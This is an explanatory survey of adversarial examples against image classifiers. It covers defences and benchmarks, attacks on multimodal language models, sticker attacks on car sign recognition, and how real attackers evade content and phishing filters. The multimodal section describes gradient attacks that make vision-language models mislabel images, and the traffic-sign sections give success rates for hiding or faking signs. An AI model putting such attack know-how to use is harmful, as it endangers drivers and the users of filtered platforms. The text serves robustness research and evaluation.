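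Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on altered, relabelled pictures made with ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. With only five designs this is modest evidence, but Nakkiran's adversarial examples fit the pattern, since they don't transfer and a new network learns nothing useful from them.

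Adversarial examples do not always transfer from one model to another. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports a large study in which targeted examples, designed to produce one particular wrong label, did not transfer between different model designs. Attackers can improve their chances by altering an image until it fools several substitute models at once. But *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that some vulnerable models appear to have no adversarial examples in common with others, and that the reasons for transfer are not well understood.

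### Are people fooled too?

If adversarial examples transfer between very different networks, they might also transfer to people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once. They first blurred the networks' input to match how the eye blurs the edges of the visual field. They could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, which is enough for people to notice but too little to hide what the photograph shows.

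Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the team flipped the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. This should degrade the image just as much, but it changed the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time. People made more mistakes with the adversarial pattern than with the upside-down one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but marginal for spiders and snakes.

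In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane. They chose the label the attack targeted more often than chance, which poor image quality alone can't explain.

People with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback in the brain may protect people who have time to look, much as it seems to help with occluded objects. But the attack used networks without feedback, so it may have been a bad match for how people see when they have time.

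### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked instead whether people can tell how a machine will label an adversarial image. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. These aren't adversarial examples in the sense defined above, because they contain no original object for people to recognise. The team reported that about nine people in ten agreed with the machine's labels more often than chance.

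Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that this measure exaggerates the agreement. With 48 labels, a person who matched the machine on only two of 48 images counted as agreeing with it, and 45% of blindfolded people would also have counted as agreeing. The table compares the original measure with the average share of images on which people and machine gave the same answer.

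| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Slightly altered digits: nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

Average agreement is above chance in every row but low in the last two. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns that resemble their label, such as one that looks like a chain-link fence.

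Dujmović and colleagues repeated the test with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared obvious features with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network called a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People evidently used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, while the network was more than 99% confident of one label out of 1,000.

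### Subtle changes and stronger ones

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, that subtle changes to photographs can bias people's choices even when they have longer to look, although the effects are small. This suggests that people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that networks use.

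According to *L-WISE* (2024), Gaziv and colleagues showed in 2023 that fairly small targeted changes can have a larger effect, making people see an object of a different category. *L-WISE* uses such changes to exaggerate the right category and help people learn to classify moths and skin lesions.

People and networks probably rely on different levels of detail. According to *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (2026), people recognise objects from a narrow range of detail, neither very coarse nor very fine, whereas many networks use a much wider range and are more vulnerable as a result. This fits the idea that networks use features that are useful but that people ignore. But making a network robust doesn't necessarily make it see as people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*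 (2026) cites some studies in which robust networks became more human-like and others in which their errors still differed from people's.

Human mistakes also affect how researchers should score classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people often misclassify CIFAR-10 pictures altered by common attacks. A picture changed so much that people no longer see the original object isn't an adversarial example, but the usual tests still count the classifier's answer as an error. Some of the gap between a classifier's score under attack and a perfect score is therefore due to a flaw in the test.

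## Can classifiers be trained to resist adversarial examples?

Classifiers can be trained to partly resist adversarial examples. The most successful method, adversarial training, involves finding the change to each training image that most misleads the network, then teaching the network to give the right label anyway. This takes extra computing time and somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Training on random noise hardly helps against attacks.

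### A minimum of a maximum

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. A common loss is −ln(probability of the correct label), which is 0.14 when the correct label gets 87% and rises to 4.6 if an attack cuts that to 1%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one formula:

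minimise over the weights θ: the average over images of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and ε the budget. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Training alternates between them:

1. **Attack.** Start from a random change within the budget. Use the gradient to move every pixel value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that has moved further than ε from the original. Repeat. For CIFAR-10, the team took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
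2. **Learn.** Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels. Then attack the updated network with the next batch.

The attack in the first step is projected gradient descent (PGD). A single large gradient step would take less computation, but training with it failed when large changes to the image were allowed. The network learned to handle the narrow set of changes that one step produces and had no resistance to PGD.

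Nobody can calculate the maximum loss for a large network, so the method depends on how close PGD comes to it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses gradients is unlikely to do much better, though it isn't proof.

Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed the method only slightly lower, at 44.04%, under a tougher standard attack.

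The same design had scored 95.2% on unaltered pictures after ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered accuracy on those pictures by about eight points, as one would expect from the theory of non-robust features.

The attack steps also take time. With ten steps, a common choice for CIFAR-10, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The network has to be larger too, since it must correctly classify every image within the budget, not only the original. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every picture the same label.

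### Why many defences looked strong and then failed

A defence can make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to one of ten evenly spaced levels. A tiny change to a value usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But if the pixel values are evenly spread, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push 56% of them across a rounding threshold, and each of those then jumps by a ninth of the scale. The attacker can find out which ones to push by leaving out the rounding when calculating the gradient.

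Researchers call this gradient masking. Randomness can have the same effect, because a gradient calculated for one random draw may be useless for the next. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference this way. RobustBench's late-2020 table lists four more published defences with 89% to 94% clean accuracy but only 0.00% to 1.35% robust accuracy.

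Robustness is hard to measure because a failed attack does not rule out a successful one. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower. In *RobustBench*, the documentation for their leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example with 50 pictures, of which the network labels 46 correctly. One attack fools it on 19 of these, leaving a robust accuracy of 54% (27 of 50). A second attack fools it on one more, lowering the figure to 52% (26 of 50). A plain PGD attack alone would have given 58%.

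AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, makes such tests comparable by combining four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. A third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so masking gradients doesn't stop it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, and the tester has no settings to tune. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

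RobustBench ranks models by their results under AutoAttack with a fixed budget. It uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a fixed set of 5,000 ImageNet images, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and colleagues generally accept only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop during classification, because defences that break these rules often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the model more robust. The team also invites outsiders to design attacks against particular models, and lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each.

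Even so, the ranking isn't final. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. By contrast, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, and that simple programs detect its altered images almost perfectly. Such detection would stop a careless attacker, but one who knows about the detector can choose changes that fool it as well. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in 2017.

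### The best scores on RobustBench

The newest entries in the tables of Croce and colleagues date from 2024. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | best (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
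| ImageNet, 4/255 | best (December 2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Adversarial training helps a great deal, but the best models are still easy to fool on many pictures. AutoAttack can change the answer on 21% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the leading network labels correctly. For ImageNet the figure is 24%, with half the perturbation budget.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved slowly. The best result was 65.87% in October 2020, and it rose by less than eight points in about four years. Robust accuracy on ImageNet improved faster, from 29.22% for a ResNet-50 in 2019, largely through newer and bigger networks. The top two ImageNet models differ by only 0.12 points, or six images, so their order means little.

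The loss of clean accuracy has almost disappeared in the CIFAR-10 rows, but the comparison favors adversarial training because the robust network is much larger than the ordinary one and was trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. The best networks with ordinary training score close to 100% on CIFAR-10.

### What scale buys

The CIFAR-10 record belongs to Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the problem would yield to more computing power. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million pictures from image generators of varying quality. For pictures of a given quality, they then fitted a formula to the results:

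loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The fitted formula also showed that earlier teams had used networks too large for their datasets. A network with less than a third of the previous record holder's weights scored about one point higher using the same amount of computation.

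The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top chips of 2024. That is up to a billion times what the record network used, and extrapolating a fitted curve that far is unreliable. The prediction is better evidence that the current method is very inefficient than that 90% is the true limit.

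To find out how much of the missing 10% was due to flaws in the test, three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 pictures that the record network got wrong under attack. The team classed 727 of them as invalid because too few of the four recognised the original class. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, as when an attack had made a cat look like a different animal.

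Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. If people get everything right that the network does, the average person would score 90.46% on the full set. Three raters from the research team are a weak basis for an exact figure, and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and hard to make out. But the raters did much better on the same pictures before the attack, so poor image quality can't explain most of their errors.

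Larger datasets have helped on ImageNet as well. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvXL, a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, and ran it on about a billion web images (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*). Their largest model beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, which puts it at about 71%. The RobustBench table doesn't include it, so 59.68% understates what adversarial training can do.

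It is less clear whether adding ordinary training data protects a model without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested six kinds of change to the pictures, including colour shifts, patterned masks, fog and other corruptions, and artistic renditions. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after the change.

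The attack success rate was 3.2 points lower for models trained on ten times as much data, and 13.4 points lower for models ten times as large. But large models usually train on large datasets, so the team also fitted both factors together. The effect of data then fell to 0.5 points, while the effect of size fell only to 12.5. Careful selection of images may matter more than their number. DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest attack success rate (10.3%), slightly below that of SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images.

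None of these changes used the model's gradients. The study measures resistance to visible disturbances, some of them quite strong, so it can't show that a large model would withstand PGD. An ordinary network can classify foggy images reasonably well and still have 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### A radius that no attack can beat

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for attacks with a proof. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a network classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise on every pixel value, and the most common label wins. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, then no change with a Euclidean norm below

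R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Take noise of 0.5, a winner with probability 0.9 and a runner-up with 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof works because an attacker can only move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes stay the same. In this example, a change of 0.32 can lower the winner's share from 90% to 74% at most, and lowering it to 50% requires a change of at least 0.64.

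The guarantee covers only small changes. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover a change of 1/255 to every value, which has a norm of 1.52. On CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values, the same radius covers changes of up to 2.9/255 per value. More noise increases the radius for a given vote but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p₁. The certificate guarantees only that the label won't change within the radius, so the label may still be wrong. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' method gave a correct label with a radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of photographs.

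Certification is also slow, because the network must label many noisy copies of each image to estimate p₁. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% sure only that p₁ is above 99.3%, which limits the radius to 1.23 with noise of 0.5.

### A claimed advance and its re-evaluation

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's paper *Ensemble everything everywhere* proposed a defence that seemed to avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training. Inspired by human vision, the defence gives the network each image at several resolutions at once, with some random noise and shifts. The network makes predictions from its intermediate layers as well as its last one, and a voting rule combines them so that no single layer can dominate. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reasoned that an attack that fools the final layer often leaves the earlier ones unaffected.

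The paper reported about 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack without adversarial training, compared with 42.66% for the best entry on RobustBench. Attacks on the new model also produced visible patterns that resembled the target class. This was an encouraging sign, because attacks on truly robust networks do the same, while attacks on ordinary networks look like noise.

Later that year, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues re-tested it in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They found that the randomness and the voting rule masked the gradients. Standard techniques for attacking such defences lowered its robust accuracy from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10, with the same budget of 8/255.

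AutoAttack had missed this because its usual form assumes a classifier without randomness, which is why RobustBench excludes random defences. The visible patterns also turned out to be weak evidence. Other defences use an image generator to clean up a picture before classifying it. Talluri reports that their robustness also collapsed once researchers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. Adversarial training has held up much better in such re-tests, and its scores usually drop by a few points at most.

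### Multimodal language models

Attackers can also fool language models that accept images, even without access to those models. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs altered to fool several other models at once, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They compared short answers with answers that the model gave after reasoning in writing. FARE-LLaVA and Delta2-LLaVA are versions of LLaVA-1.5 with light and heavy adversarial training, respectively.

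| Model | Original | Original, with reasoning | Attacked | Attacked, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The first two models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so only the drop within each row is comparable. Both large models lost more than half of their accuracy, so size alone didn't protect them. Delta2-LLaVA lost no accuracy, although adversarial training had lowered its accuracy on the original photographs by 7.5 points.

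McDonald and colleagues argue that more computation at the time of answering helps a model resist adversarial attacks mainly when the model is already somewhat robust, because a model that misperceives a picture has nothing reliable to reason about. In one example, they used a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The robust version of a reasoning model mentioned the snout 28 times in its notes. The ordinary version's notes mentioned it four times and concluded that it wasn't there, and its answer was wrong. They also cite an earlier test of OpenAI's o1, in which the most reasoning tried lowered the attacks' success rate only from 46% to 39%.

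The table supports their argument only weakly. They count a gain as real if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time, and by that standard only the two robust models gained on attacked pictures. At the more usual threshold of 5%, the gains for Qwen and the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 would count too. FARE-LLaVA, one of the robust models, gained 9.5 points and LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.5, a difference of six photographs.

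A second experiment is more convincing because the attacker had the model's gradients. The prompt asked about an object's shape, colour or texture, and the researchers added a sentence with the right answer and told the model to trust it over the picture. Repeating the sentence five times was a crude way to add computation. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack on LLaVA-1.5 needed about six steps without the sentence and seven with it. For FARE-LLaVA, the number rose from 19 to 27. Delta2-LLaVA withstood all 100 steps with or without the sentence.

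With a budget of 64/255, the repeated sentence raised the number of steps needed to attack Delta2-LLaVA from 25 to 63. This only delays an attacker who can run more steps. However, the attack that made this model call a football a cube gave the ball a visibly boxy shape, so the answer was no longer plainly wrong.

These models date from 2023 to 2025, and the newest systems may do better. But the results give no reason to expect that better general reasoning alone will solve the problem.

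### Resistance to one kind of change

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, noted research showing that adversarial training with PGD mainly protects a network against the types of attack used in training. Attackers can use other types. Adversarial training can also make networks more vulnerable to some ordinary disturbances. Croce and colleagues found that a normal CIFAR-10 network scored 74.4% on images with dense artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%.

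Zimmerli and colleagues saw the same limit in a different kind of training, which put coloured geometric masks on half of a ResNet-50's training pictures. The network could then handle masks of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. Talluri describes a larger comparison, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the worst combination of attack and strength, the models did worse than random guessing, though that result must depend heavily on how strong the strongest attacks were.

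Defenders of the standard tests reply that some resistance carries over to other kinds of image changes. Adversarial training improves average accuracy across many corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures, although it doesn't help with fog. One adversarially trained network in the tables of Croce and colleagues scores 82.82% on these corruptions, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network, though it is also larger and had extra training data. AdvXL set robustness records under three different norms. But resistance doesn't carry over reliably. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, an adversarially trained network from 2020 scored 36.09%, slightly below an ordinary ResNet-50 at 39.48%.

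A second reply is that the narrow test is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make larger or different changes can usually make the small ones too, so a classifier that fails at 4/255 will also fail against that attacker. But a high score covers only the changes that the tester allowed. Defenders can add more kinds of change to the maximum in the training formula, but each one makes the search longer, and they have to think of it before the attacker does.

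## Do attackers use adversarial images outside the laboratory?

In most laboratory tests, the attacker gives the classifier an image file and controls every pixel value in it. Someone who wants to fool a camera has much less control. Printers alter colours, daylight changes, and the object may be at any distance or angle from the camera. These effects can easily change pixel values by more than 8/255, a typical perturbation budget. People who want to get a picture past an online filter do control the file, but available evidence suggests that they use far simpler methods than those in research papers.

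### Attacks that survive printing

A printed attack has to work under many conditions, so its designer simulates them and looks for the pattern that misleads the classifier most on average:

maximise over patterns: the average, over distances, angles and lighting, of the classifier's loss on a picture of the pattern.

Designers usually also give up on making the change invisible, since a camera may not pick up faint changes at all.

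Several teams showed in 2017 and 2018 that altered physical objects can fool image-recognition networks. Brown and colleagues printed a sticker that made a network label a banana "toaster" when the sticker lay next to it. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles. Eykholt and colleagues put conspicuous stickers on stop signs to make networks misread or miss them.

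How well a printed attack works depends heavily on distance. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks designed to hide a stop sign from a detector, printed them and tested them outdoors. The attacks came from Eykholt's team, Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). The table shows how often the detector missed the sign when the attacker had full access to the detector.

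| Distance | Eykholt | Zhao | Jia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

Each attack targeted a different detector, so the columns don't show which attack is best. All three are much weaker at some distances than at others, and a car approaching a sign passes through all of those distances.

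### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers don't publish their sign-recognition software, so an attacker has to design stickers against another detector and hope they also fool the car. Wang and colleagues tried this on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, whose brands were among the 15 best-selling in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. There were three attacks, with one version designed against each of two openly available detectors, making 30 combinations.

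The team drove each car towards the sign three times per combination, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking garage in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Success against unfamiliar detectors, original paper | Successful combinations on cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
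| Eykholt | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs. The other 28 failed every time. Results on research models were a poor guide to results on cars, since the attack with the best published record never worked. Jia's team had also reported success against one commercial car but did not name the model.

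One limit of the test is that Wang's team had to rebuild the attacks, because none of the original teams had released their code. The low test speed of 5 miles per hour may also have helped the cars. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so its software has far more chances to detect the sign.

### Why remembering a sign helps

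Wang and colleagues suspected that many attacks failed because the cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there.

If one detection is enough for the car to remember a sign, an attack that hides the sign has to succeed at every moment of the approach. An attack that makes a false sign appear only has to succeed once. Suppose the approach consists of five moments and each attack has a 50% chance at each of them, independently of the others:

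hiding a real sign: 0.5⁵ = 3%

making a false sign appear: 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%.

The team applied a more detailed version of this calculation to the printed attacks in the distance table, using common driving speeds and a range of assumptions about how long a car might need to memorise a sign. The estimated success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for Eykholt's attack, from 87.1% to 45.1% for Zhao's, and from 47.5% to 5.2% for Jia's.

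These estimates may be too low because they treat the moments as independent. On the real cars, every combination either worked all three times or failed all three times, which suggests that a sticker that fools a car at one moment will often fool it at the next. Memory also can't explain all of the results. Both successes were against a car that remembers stop signs, while all six attacks on the one car without a memory failed. The stickers probably didn't transfer to that car's software.

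Memory also makes it easier to fool a car with a false sign. The team estimated that Zhao's method, used against research detectors the attacker had no access to, would make a false stop sign appear 64.2% of the time but hide a real one only 12.4% of the time. They did not test false signs on the cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, but a result from one system is weak evidence about others.

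### Altered images on social media

All of these attackers were researchers. To find out what criminals do, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected 4,042,698 images for *Stealthy Porn* from the Chinese social networks Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo between March and August 2018. They were looking for pornographic advertisements altered to get past automatic filters. Such images carry a web address, an account name or a QR code. Most promote sexual services, but some advertise gambling or drugs.

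The team's program first looked for text or a QR code, then for people, and then checked each person separately for sexual content. It kept only images that at least one of four widely used filters had missed. This left 4,353 images, or about one in 930. On a test set in which half of the images were altered advertisements, the program was right about 91% of the images it flagged. That share could be lower among millions of ordinary pictures, though the paper describes more than 4,000 of the images as confirmed.

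The alterations were crude and easy to see:

| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 images |
| --- | --- |
| Adding random noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotating the picture | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changing the colours | 3.7% |
| Adding a texture | 3.0% |
| Making the picture partly transparent | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combined several alterations. Random noise is a weak attack when it has to stay invisible, but these advertisers could add as much as they liked, as long as viewers still recognised the picture. More than a third of the images relied on occlusion, such as a cartoon sticker over the part of the body that a filter would detect.

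The filters from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures overstate how well the alterations work in general, because the team left out any image that all four filters caught. The filters date from 2018, and current ones may do better.

Yuan and colleagues then searched for images with nearly invisible changes that had fooled all the filters, and found none. To check that their program could detect such images, they used a standard research attack to make 200 that fooled Yahoo's filter. The program flagged 196 of them, so it probably didn't miss many similar images from real advertisers.

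China's strict rules on pornography give advertisers there an unusually strong reason to alter images. In a smaller search of about 80,000 Twitter images, the team found only six altered advertisements.

### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or other company to steal passwords. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a security company whose phishing detector relies on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them. Because the system referred these pages to experts, they hadn't fully evaded it.

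The vast majority of the pages differed from everything in the detector's training data, which alone may explain why it gave uncertain results. The team then examined a small part of the remainder and found tricks that attackers had used for decades. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The sample is small and includes only pages on which the detector gave uncertain results, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all phishing pages attackers had deliberately altered to evade the detector.

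*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* found similar results with a much larger collection of 451,000 real phishing sites. It tested detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. Some that had been very accurate on curated test sets did much worse on these sites. Attackers got past them mainly by targeting weaknesses in the steps of the detection process, imitating harmless logos, or using simple measures such as removing the logo, which leaves logo-based detectors with nothing to compare.

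### Searching incident records

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from an attacker's use of gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites their work for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade such systems. It adds no new data.

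Other collections contain more cases, but many involve no real attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Some of the attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In other cases, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

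Armed forces have a clearer motive to mislead image recognition. Press reports from 2023 and 2024 describe Russian bombers parked with car tyres on their wings, possibly to confuse missiles that compare a camera image with a stored picture of the target. But photographs can't show whether the tyres made any missile miss.

### Does an attacker need an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most research on defences assumes an attacker who doesn't exist. In the standard test, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only slightly. The team looked for real situations that would impose different limits on an attacker:

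| Limit on the attacker | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody may be able to detect the change | none found |
| The original content must survive | streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The result must not look suspicious | a banned person, in disguise, passing a face-recognition camera and guards |
| The image must carry a message | a spam advertisement inside a picture |
| No limit | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

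Viewers of a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a wide border. Spammers can design an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. The advertisers in Yuan's study had similar freedom and, as expected, made visible changes.

Gilmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to stop signs. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works in any light. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind also blows them down.

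They also point out that an attacker may not need to change an image. Every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary images, so an attacker can submit one after another until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence can make this easier. Adversarial training raised the error rate of Mądry's network, described in the previous section, from 4.8% to 12.7% on unaltered pictures, so the average number of random pictures needed to find an error fell from about 21 to 8.

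Gilmer and colleagues then tested a similar network that Mądry's team had trained on handwritten digits, which had held up well against small changes. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the network got every picture wrong. A cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the network, drew a single line across the picture in a random direction and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), Borji raises the same concern and calls for classifiers that withstand visible changes, rotation, blur and occlusion together. Borji adds that usually nobody watches the input to systems that handle millions of images, so attackers have little reason to hide their changes.

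### What the standard test is good for

Defenders of the small-change test can reply that it was never meant to show what a typical criminal would do. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended it as an easily measured toy problem whose solutions they hoped would carry over to harder ones. The test also lets researchers compare models, and passing it is a minimum requirement for a secure classifier. But Gilmer and colleagues say the best solutions mainly improve results on the test itself and don't seem to carry over.

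Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of its argument. In his view, the overall number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. An attacker who submits random photographs may eventually find an error, but it may not be the one they need. A gradient attack can reliably produce a chosen error on a chosen image.

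Goodfellow suggests choosing a defence by estimating how often attackers will be present. Mądry's figures show how this works. Adversarial training cost 7.9 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered pictures and gained 45.8 points on attacked ones, if an ordinary network gets all of those wrong. If p is the share of images that come from attackers, the defence breaks even when

(1 − p) × 7.9 = p × 45.8, so p = 14.7%.

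Few systems face attacks on 15% of their images, but this calculation counts all errors equally. If an error on an attacked image does 100 times as much harm as any other, the defence breaks even when only 0.17% of images come from attackers. The gain applies only to attackers who stay within the small budget, and the advertisers in Yuan's sample didn't.

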